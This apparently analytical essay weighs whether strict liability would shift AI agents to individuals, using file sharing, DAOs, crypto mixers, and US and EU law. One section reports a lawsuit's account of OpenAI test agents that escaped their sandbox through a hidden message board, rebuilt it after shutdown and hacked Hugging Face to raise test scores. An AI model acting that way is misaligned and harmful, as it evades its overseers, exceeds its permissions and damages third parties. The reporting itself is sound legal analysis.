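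Four days before the announcement, a drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and tore a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely but was out of action for several days during the emergency. According to federal prosecutors, the operator had launched the drone from a car park in Santa Monica, flown it more than two kilometres and lost sight of it. The operator agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge, pay for the repairs, which cost at least $65,169, and do 150 hours of community service. Defence lawyers said the operator had relied on DJI's flight limits and that those limits had failed.

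In this case, investigators found the operator, who accepted the whole repair bill. But if the plane had crashed, hardly any individual could have covered the loss.

No study appears to show that liability moved drone flying from companies to individuals. The claim would be hard to test, because hobbyists were flying drones in large numbers before most companies had found a use for them.

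## Evidence from file sharing and cryptocurrency

Software costs almost nothing to copy, whereas anyone who takes over work from an aircraft company has to build or buy an aircraft. A lawsuit that closes one software supplier may therefore leave many others offering the same thing. In file sharing and cryptocurrency, people also redesigned the software, or the organisation behind it, in ways that left victims with hardly anyone worth suing.

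### How file-sharing programs lost their defendants

File-sharing programs let people copy music and films from each other's computers, mostly without the copyright owners' permission. Suing the users was impractical because there were millions of them, so record and film companies sued the providers of the programs.

Under US law, a provider was liable for its users' copying mainly if it knew about the copying and materially contributed to it, or if it profited from the copying and had the right and ability to supervise it. Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, describes how programmers responded by designing software that left them with less knowledge and control.

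| Program | How users found files | What the provider gave up | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | An index on the company's own servers | Nothing | Napster lost |
| Aimster | A similar service with encrypted messages | Knowledge of what users were sharing | Aimster lost |
| Grokster and Morpheus | An index spread across users' computers | Control over the network | Both won twice, then lost in the Supreme Court |
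| BitTorrent | Websites run by other people | The index and the network | Nobody had sued a provider over users' copying when Giblin wrote |

Napster's users stored the music on their own computers, but the company's servers held an index of who had each song. The company could therefore block users or remove songs from the index, and this control helped make it liable.

Two programmers then wrote Gnutella in two weeks to do the same job without a central index. Their employer, AOL, quickly withdrew the program, but thousands of people had already downloaded it, and others soon published working code. Gnutella's use rose by 17% the day after Napster shut down permanently.

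Gnutella passed its traffic through all its users, and early on the network collapsed for more than a month as it grew. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, argues that networks designed to avoid liability usually have such problems, because a network with nobody in charge is harder to keep fast, stable and free of fake files. The next design, FastTrack, was a compromise that gave the indexing work to the users with the fastest computers. Grokster, Kazaa and an early version of Morpheus all used it, and people downloaded Kazaa about 317 million times in less than four years.

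Courts disagreed about whether these designs should protect the providers. Aimster's creator said encryption made it impossible to know what users were sharing. In 2003, a federal appeals court called this wilful blindness and said Aimster would have to show that preventing the copying was disproportionately expensive. In 2004, a different appeals court sided with Grokster and Morpheus because they could not supervise people who already had the software. As Giblin points out, that decision rewarded companies for making their products impossible to control.

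The Supreme Court overturned the second decision in 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. It found signs of that aim in how the companies pursued former Napster users, failed to develop filters and relied on advertising income that grew with use.

### A design that was not just for avoiding liability

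The new rule depended on intent, so it was hard to apply to BitTorrent. Bram Cohen wrote the program to help music fans share large concert recordings legally. It splits a file into pieces, and each user passes on the pieces they have while collecting the rest, so a file spreads faster as more people download it.

Early versions of BitTorrent had no search function. Users found files through independent websites, and separate servers called trackers connected users to each other. Later versions could work without trackers, and the Pirate Bay, a website known for pirated material, turned its tracker off in 2009.

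BitTorrent's design was also better for legal uses. Twitter used it to cut its server update time from 40 minutes to 12 seconds. Giblin points out that BitTorrent disproved an assumption Wu had shared, that a file-sharing network could not be both highly efficient and outside its provider's control.

A court therefore can't tell from the design alone whether a programmer was trying to escape liability. Cohen's public statements suggest that he wasn't. But FurthurNet, an earlier program for the same music fans, blocked recordings that the musicians had not agreed to share. BitTorrent had no such filter, which Giblin thinks could have counted against Cohen in court.

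### What happened after the rights holders won

Rights holders won every major copyright case against file-sharing providers, and most of the large commercial providers settled or closed. BearShare, for example, settled for $30 million. This fits the first step in the displacement claim, that liability makes solvent companies withdraw.

Others then supplied the same capability. SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software, listed 2,180 file-sharing projects in October 2007 and 3,502 in December 2008. Many of these projects had no apparent way to make money. A media measurement company estimated that 9.35 million people were sharing files at any one time in 2007.

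Giblin concludes that the Supreme Court's decision led directly to this growth. The counts are weak evidence for that, because both come from more than two years after the decision and there is no reliable count from before it. They may also include projects that hardly anyone used, and SourceForge itself may have been growing. The number of programs might have risen without any lawsuits.

The contrast between FastTrack and BitTorrent is better evidence. FastTrack's owners kept its source code secret, so nobody else could easily maintain it. After they settled in 2006, its share of file-sharing traffic in Germany fell to 0.06%. BitTorrent's source code was public, and by 2007 people had written scores of compatible programs. A court could have stopped one programmer from distributing a version, but others would have kept distributing theirs. Giblin argues that this is why rights holders stopped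 suing software providers.

Writing a replacement also took little effort. In 2004, the computer scientist Edward Felten published a working file-sharing program 15 lines long. Other programmers competed to write a shorter one, and at least one wrote a six-line version.

File sharing barely supports the third link, that the newcomers take less care. The commercial providers had not been careful either, and roughly 90% of the use of Grokster and Morpheus infringed copyright. An illegal copy of a song does about the same harm whichever program makes it, so in the break-even test, total harm falls unless all the lost activity comes back. All of it may well have come back in this case, and BitTorrent also made films much easier to copy.

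File-sharing providers' liability for their users' copying depended on knowledge, control and intent, so a programmer could avoid it by giving up control and advertising carefully. Strict liability for all the copying would have closed that loophole, but a volunteer who had no money or could not be identified would still have had little reason to stop.

### What reduced the copying

After giving up on software providers, rights holders pressed internet service providers to police their customers. They also lobbied for laws to penalise people who repeatedly shared files illegally. But licensed services probably did more to reduce piracy than the lawsuits.

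Some of the best evidence comes from the US television network NBC, which removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store in December 2007. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) compared NBC's programmes with those of other networks and found that the withdrawal increased piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4%. The extra illegal downloads were about twice the number of iTunes purchases that NBC had given up.

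This resembles the first two links of the displacement claim, although NBC did not withdraw because of liability. Piracy rose by more than legal purchases fell, perhaps because people who learned to use BitTorrent downloaded more than they would have bought. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the drop was not statistically significant. Some users may therefore not go back to the legal market when a supplier does.

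Streaming later gave people a cheap and convenient alternative. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, found that the growth of Spotify reduced both music piracy and paid downloads. The lawsuits may have helped by removing the easiest free programs while licensed services were getting started.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be a safer agent, offered by a solvent company, that is good and cheap enough to keep people from seeking alternatives.

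### Organisations with no company behind them

File-sharing programmers changed what their software did, while some cryptocurrency developers changed who was in charge of theirs. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its financial records and rules on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Members hold governance tokens, which let them vote on matters such as how to spend the group's money. Many DAOs have never registered as companies, and their members may be anonymous.

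bZx, a cryptocurrency trading and lending service, started out under an ordinary company. Quimbee's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a summary of a lawsuit against it, explains that the company transferred about $80 million in assets to a DAO and dissolved. Baker McKenzie's *The Ooki DAO Lawsuit* (2023) quotes one of the founders telling the community that, when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

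In November 2021, a hacker stole about $55 million from the service through a phishing attack. The DAO voted to replace its users' lost bZx tokens and repay their other losses over time, but CoinMarketCap reports that users found the repayment schedule unacceptable. Nineteen users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence.

The users' lawyers argued that the DAO was a general partnership. In US law, people who run a business together for profit without registering a company can be general partners, even if they never meant to be. *Sarcuni v. bZx* (2023), the users' complaint, points out that each partner is then liable for all of the partnership's debts. Someone with a small share of the tokens could therefore owe one plaintiff's entire $110,000 loss.

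In March 2023, a federal judge in California allowed the partnership claims to go ahead against defendants who allegedly held governance tokens, including two investment companies, according to Kitco's *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* (2023). The judge dismissed the claims against defendants who were not alleged to have held any, as The Block's *DAO token holders are plausibly liable, judge rules in bZx class action* (2023) reports. This was an early ruling on whether the case could proceed, so it awarded no damages.

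Another California judge made a similar ruling in November 2024 about Lido, a DAO whose service lets people earn returns on their cryptocurrency. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued, and the judge allowed claims against three venture capital firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the investor alleged that they had helped run the DAO. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the complaint did not describe enough involvement. This ruling also came at an early stage of the case and awarded no damages.

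Partnership law can make rich investors liable for the debts of a DAO that looked judgment-proof. But it might lead those investors to stop voting or sell their tokens, which would leave anonymous members in charge. DAOs can also protect their members from partnership liability by registering. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming have passed laws that limit liability for DAOs. A victim may then be able to collect only what the DAO itself owns.

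### What anyone collected

bZx encouraged its users to move to a successor, Ooki DAO, in December 2021, a month after the hack. The following September, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki for running an illegal trading platform. It could not find anyone at Ooki to accept the legal papers, according to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, so it posted them in the website's help chat and an online forum.

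Nobody came to court to defend Ooki. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who appeared could have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable. In June 2023, the court ordered Ooki to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also banned Ooki from trading and ordered it to close its website. According to a CFTC statement, the order covered outside companies that hosted the site or registered its address.

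There seems to be no public record of anyone paying the $643,542. The only clearly recorded payment in either bZx case is the $250,000 the founders paid to settle with the regulator, which is less than half a percent of the $55 million stolen. It was a penalty for illegal trading, so it did not compensate the victims of the hack.

Closing the website may have had more effect than the penalty. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023) suggests that closing it could be the only way to make the ban work, since most people used the website to reach the trading software. Someone with enough technical skill might still have used the software directly. The order worked through web hosts and other ordinary companies that a court could easily reach.

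In March 2025, a Texas judge entered a default judgment against another DAO, Bancor. Investors who said they had lost money on its exchange had posted a summons online and received no reply. Corso (2025) reports in *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO* that it was unclear who would pay any penalties. In both default cases, the plaintiffs won easily because nobody defended the DAO, but that also left them nobody obvious to collect from.

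### Developers who published the code and gave up control

A victim could also sue the people who wrote the software. Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange built on smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Unidentified scammers used it to sell worthless tokens, so the buyers sued the company that developed Uniswap and some of its investors.

A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in 2023. The judge compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone had used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to the judge. On the federal claims, the buyers could then pursue only the scammers, whom they could not identify.

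The judge's comparison fits less well when an AI agent causes harm nobody asked for. The bank robber chose to commit a crime, but the patient in the clinic example only asked for an appointment. A closer comparison would be a self-driving car that hits someone while taking its passenger to the dentist.

Tornado Cash shows how giving up control can affect civil, regulatory and criminal cases differently. It is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. People can use it for ordinary financial privacy, but North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen money. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in August 2022.

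Tornado Cash's developers had made its main smart contracts immutable, so nobody could change or remove them. According to Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain 2024 Year End Review* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that these contracts were not "property" under sanctions law. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

The same design did not protect the developers from prosecution. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. US prosecutors relied partly on the website the developers had run and the money they had made from the service.

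Congress has considered protecting developers from some of these charges. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill under which developers who never control customers' money would not count as money transmitters. Supporters of open-source AI make a similar case for exempting people who publish a model but do not run it.

Prison sentences do not compensate victims. They also usually require proof that the developer knew what was happening or intended it, which would be hard to show for an accident like the one at the clinic.

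Prosecutors can also find people whom an ordinary victim could not. Investigators used forensic evidence to link Roman Sterlingov to another mixer, Bitcoin Fog, which he ran. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found this evidence reliable enough and upheld his conviction. A dental clinic trying to recover $200,000 could hardly afford a similar investigation.

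### What carries over to AI agents

The harness that turns a model into an agent is ordinary software, so volunteers can copy and improve it much as they did with BitTorrent. Suing the developer of an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. An agent that runs only on a company's servers is more like Napster, because the company can switch it off for everyone.

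Anonymity is also possible with AI agents. Someone could run an agent under a false name and pay for its computing power with cryptocurrency. A DAO could do the same on a larger scale, with its members voting on what the agent should do.

An unemployed programmer wrote BitTorrent, but training a leading AI model costs far more than an individual like him could afford. That cost limits the number of developers, and most of them have money and a reputation to protect. Liability might therefore have little effect on models that are already public but a large effect on whether developers publish the next one. If they stopped publishing models, the public ones would gradually fall behind, much as FastTrack did after its owners stopped supporting it.

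AI agents also differ from file sharing in their need for computing power. BitTorrent can grow without anyone paying for large servers because each new user helps distribute the files, but each new AI agent needs computing power of its own. A court could order hosting companies to stop serving people who rent that power, as in the Ooki case. This would not work against a model small enough to run on a home computer.

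Wu also gives reasons to think copyright was unusually easy to undermine. Its enforcement depended on a small number of publishers and distributors, and many people saw nothing wrong with breaking it. In a 2000 survey, 78% of people who downloaded music did not think of it as stealing. An earlier government survey found that 63% of people thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend, while 76% objected to selling copies. Presumably far fewer people would defend wrecking a clinic's database, so fewer volunteers may be willing to maintain an agent known for doing that.

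File sharers also wanted the illegal copying that caused the harm, so a program that blocked it was useless to most of them. The patient, by contrast, wanted an appointment and had no use for a break-in. Many users would probably accept a safer agent if it did the job nearly as well. Demand for riskier agents is likely to be strongest where a careful company would refuse the task or where its safeguards would make the agent much slower or more expensive.

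## Who is liable for AI agents under current law

The displacement claim is about what would happen if AI companies were strictly liable for their agents. No country appears to have a general rule of that kind. In the United States, the victim of an accident involving an AI agent usually has to prove negligence. The European Union is about to make companies strictly liable for some kinds of harm caused by defective software, with an exemption for volunteers who give software away. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

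### Negligence in the United States

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability for accidents that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ramakrishnan. It applies to everyone else too. In California, according to a state Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". A large AI company, a volunteer who writes a harness and a hobbyist who runs it all owe this duty.

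A victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Defendants can dispute each of these points. For example, a woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI said it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone.

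The dental clinic might lose because of the kind of harm it suffered. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not recover the income they lost when thousands of residents moved out. The clinic would have to argue that its wrecked database counts as damaged property, and US courts disagree about whether data is property.

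The clinic would have a much easier case if an employee had broken into the booking system while doing their job. The break-in would be a deliberate wrong, and employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, however careful the supervision. But software is not a legal person, so it can't commit a wrong that someone else is liable for. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of the article's examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and nobody is liable under existing negligence law.

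### Product liability

US law also makes companies strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products they sell. The victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. In many states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the company was careful enough.

It is unclear whether product liability law covers AI. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and service providers are normally liable only for negligence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any higher court had reviewed the ruling. Victims now often claim both strict liability and negligence. MLex's *Artificial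 Intelligence* lists both among the claims in a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT.

Even if AI models are products, product liability law applies mainly to businesses that sell or distribute them commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover harm from agents a company uses only internally, from stolen models or from many open-source releases. A company selling an agent could therefore be strictly liable for a defect, while a volunteer giving away the same agent would be liable only for negligence. The volunteer would then have a legal advantage in addition to any advantage from being unable to pay damages.

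### California's ban on blaming the agent

In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself. To explain the need for the bill, its author cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

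This is not strict liability, so the victim still needs some other ground for the claim, such as negligence. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault. The patient in the clinic example couldn't argue that the agent did it, but could argue that nobody would expect a request for an appointment to end in a break-in. Courts will have to draw the line between the forbidden argument and the permitted one. The argument that nobody would expect a break-in should get weaker as more people hear about agents committing them.

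The section treats rich companies and hobbyists alike. But defendants' freedom to blame others could matter a lot when one of them can't pay. Suppose the clinic's loss counts as property damage, and a jury finds the hobbyist 90% at fault for running the agent without safeguards and the developer 10% at fault for releasing a model prone to break-ins. In California, defendants who share the blame for a financial loss are each liable for all of it. The clinic could collect $5,000 from the hobbyist and the other $195,000 from the developer.

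Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. There the clinic would get $20,000 from the developer and $5,000 from the hobbyist, and bear $175,000 of the loss itself. California's rule already works much like residual liability if the victim can show that the developer was at least slightly negligent.

### The suit over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 September, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case against an AI developer over its rogue systems.

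Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint at length. LASST draws much of its account from reports by OpenAI and the research non-profit METR, and alleges the following:

- OpenAI tested an internal model's hacking skills without the filters that normally stop high-risk cyber activity.
- The agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board. They used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet by 26 May, and took control of it on 26 June.
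- OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later. The agents quickly built another message board.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines.

About 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to the complaint. They were looking for data that would help them score better on the test.

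LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids people to access a computer "knowingly and without permission". Knowledge is harder to prove than negligence, and strict liability would require neither. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so LASST has to show that somebody acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

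The first argument has some support in the METR report, which LASST cites as showing that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But to accept this argument, a court would have to treat what the agents wrote as OpenAI's own knowledge. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense, but it doesn't clearly attribute an agent's knowledge to the company.

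The argument about staff depends on what people at OpenAI knew and when. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July looks like LASST's most useful fact on this point, and a negligence claim could naturally centre on it too.

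LASST also faces difficulties because it was not the target of the attack. The computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system sue for damages, but Hugging Face, the owner in this case, has not joined the suit. LASST instead relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument has some chance. But section 1714.46 covers harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that staff time at a non-profit is too remote from the attack to count.

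LASST is seeking court orders and its legal fees, but not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" but the suit "completely without merit". The court had not ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny covered the case on 3 October.

Even if LASST wins, OpenAI won't owe Hugging Face anything. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that Hugging Face was not acting for "structural reasons". A company with plenty of money can therefore avoid paying for harm if the victim doesn't sue.

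The case is a poor guide to how the law would treat a hobbyist, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. With an open-weight model, a court would have to separate the developer's part in the accident from the deployer's.

### Europe's strict liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to the rule that the displacement claim assumes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers, who are strictly liable for defects.

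A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in some cases. For example, if a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, the court presumes that it was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

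The clinic could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and the directive excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data. A stranger could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a business that lost its customer records would have to rely on other national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

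The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to its preamble, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. Volunteers who publish a free harness would probably qualify. If a company builds that harness into a paid product, the company is strictly liable for defects in the harness, and the volunteers still are not. But if a hobbyist downloads the harness directly and runs it at home, perhaps nobody is strictly liable.

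It is harder to tell whether the directive's exemption for free and open-source software covers large companies that publish open-weight models. Giving software away can still be a commercial activity under the directive, for instance if the supplier collects personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Courts have yet to decide whether publishing a model to attract customers to paid services also counts. Some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what purpose, so the model may not qualify as "free and open-source".

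When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes others liable, such as the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This works well for imported physical goods, but a model downloaded from a foreign website may have no importer. Member states may also set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, but they don't have to.

The EU considered going further. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025, the Commission announced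 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a European clinic still has to prove its case under ordinary national rules.

### Bills that would change the rule

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, would have made the developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using them. Such a rule is meant to protect outsiders, such as a clinic harmed by a hobbyist's AI agent. The developer would have had to pay even when someone else was running the model, so the hobbyist's lack of money would have mattered less. The bill did not pass that year.

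In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue AI developers under a new federal claim based on product liability. Other proposals cover companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan lists a Michigan bill that would let children harmed by them claim punitive damages, and a Florida bill that would allow claims of up to $10,000 per violation. California has already passed a law that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. None of these measures would help the victim of an agent that breaks into a business very much.

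Other bills would protect developers. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would shield them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products at work, if the developers publish details of how the systems work. This would leave more of the liability with the professional, who often has insurance. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against injury claims. It did not become law that year.

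Shielding developers from liability could create the problem that opponents of strict liability fear, because the clinic could then sue only the hobbyist.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

US courts could also introduce strict liability without new legislation, by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. Under a widely used test, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

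Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote the Noema essay comparing frontier AI with dynamite, argues that developing the most advanced systems should meet this test. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so even careful developers leave some risk. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing for harm from that risk. Victims also have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible if researchers don't know what would have worked. Weil's *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* also proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become uninsurable catastrophes, so that developers account for those risks before a catastrophe happens.

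The argument is more convincing for training a frontier model, which only a few companies do, than for running an everyday agent, which is becoming common. It is also limited to physical harm, so a court that accepted all of it might still find that a wrecked appointment database doesn't qualify.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring. An agent that can find the flaw in the clinic's booking software could also help the clinic fix it. Suppose releasing an agent would bring $30 million in benefits and cause $8 million of expected harm, and the company would receive $5 million of the benefits. Society would gain $22 million, but a strictly liable company would lose $3 million, so it would not release the agent. Under negligence, a court can count all the benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

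Negligence can fail in the opposite direction. If the total benefit were only $6 million, the release would do more harm than good, but the company would still gain $5 million unless a court found the release itself negligent. Courts rarely ask whether someone should have carried out an activity at all. A government could also keep strict liability and subsidise the most useful tools, though it would have to know which those were.

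Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs to change to deal with AI and proposes two changes. First, developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This would let the clinic sue over a purely financial loss. Second, if a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The clinic could then rely on the break-in itself as evidence of negligence. These changes would narrow the practical difference between negligence and strict liability for the most obvious failures.

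Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and doubts that any change to the liability rule can fix this. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance. The Hugging Face case shows why the worry about disclosure is reasonable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI published a technical report anyway, and LASST used it as evidence, which may lead the next company to publish less.

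### Free code and "as is" licences

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that developers can be sued over free software, though people often assume otherwise. US courts once protected charities from lawsuits on the grounds that they did good, but most states abandoned this immunity in the twentieth century. Choi argues that immunity for open-source AI would revive the same discredited idea. Giving a model to the public may be generous and useful, but the usual reasons for requiring people to take care still apply.

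This supports a duty of care, but the victim still has to show that the developer breached it. That may be hard when the developer gave up control of the software by publishing it. Ramakrishnan explains that anyone with a little technical skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor or correct it. A negligence claim would therefore focus on the decision to publish and the testing beforehand. The developer could reply that someone else's later changes to the model caused the accident.

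Open-source licences usually provide software "as is", without any warranty, and exclude the developers' liability. The licence is an agreement between the developers and the people who use the software. It may well defeat a claim by a hobbyist whose own files the agent deleted, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce these terms, especially after serious carelessness or a physical injury. The clinic never agreed to the licence, so the licence does not limit its claim. Under the EU directive, a company can't use contract terms to limit its liability for the harms the directive covers, even to its own customers.

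A licence can still affect who ultimately bears the loss. Some licences require the user to reimburse the developer for any claims that result from their use of the model. If the clinic won $200,000 from the developer, the developer could then demand that money from the hobbyist, but it would recover no more from the hobbyist than the clinic could have.

### How the rules differ by party

Every row of the table assumes that an agent breaks into a stranger's home computer and destroys their personal files. The EU column also assumes that the supplier released the software after 9 December 2026.

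| Who is responsible for the agent | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells it or runs it as a paid service | Negligence; also strict liability for defects if courts treat software as a product | Strict liability for defects |
| A company that uses it only for internal tests | Negligence; probably no product liability | Probably national law, usually based on fault |
| A company that publishes the model for free | Negligence; product liability is doubtful | Strict liability for defects if publication counts as a commercial activity |
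| Volunteers who give away the harness | Negligence; probably no product liability | Exempt from the directive; national law, usually based on fault |
| A company that builds the volunteers' harness into a paid product | The same as for any other seller | Strict liability for defects, including those in the harness |
| A hobbyist who runs it at home | Negligence | National law, usually based on fault |

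## Whether AI agents can move to individuals and small projects

A hobbyist no longer needs an AI company to supply an agent. Free harnesses are easy to find, and many work with either a company's model or an open-weight one. The choice of model matters for liability because it determines whether anyone who could pay damages is still involved when the agent acts.

### Three ways to run an agent

The developer can run the whole agent itself. It then controls both the model and the harness, so it can add an approval step for every customer at once or switch the agent off. Its account and payment records also show who was using the agent.

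Alternatively, someone can run an independent harness that sends each request to a company's model over the internet. The connection is called an API, and users usually pay by the amount of text that passes through it. The company can refuse a dangerous request or close the account. But the user controls the tools, so the company can't require a person to approve each step, and it sees only what the harness sends.

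In the third arrangement, the harness and an open-weight model run on the user's machine. The developer can't refuse requests, fix a flaw or switch the model off, and may never learn the user exists.

| | Developer runs the agent | Independent harness, company's model | Independent harness, open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restrict it | The developer | The developer can restrict the model, but only the user controls the tools | The user |
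| Who can help to trace the user | The developer | The developer, unless the user bought access through a reseller | The user's internet provider, and any websites where the agent has an account |
| Who could pay for harm | The developer | The user, and the developer if a court holds it liable | The user, and the developer if the law makes it answer for publishing the model |

The last two rows depend on the details of the accident. In the clinic example, the appointment might reveal who the patient is. An agent that broke in under a false name would leave fewer clues.

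If developers were strictly liable for whatever their models did through other people's harnesses, they would have a reason to block those harnesses or charge more for them. This would not affect people who already run everything at home, so the displacement claim depends largely on whether users of the first two arrangements would switch to the third.

### How OpenClaw grew

The best-known independent harness is OpenClaw, which works with whichever model the user chooses. It can read email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run programs, and users give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025.

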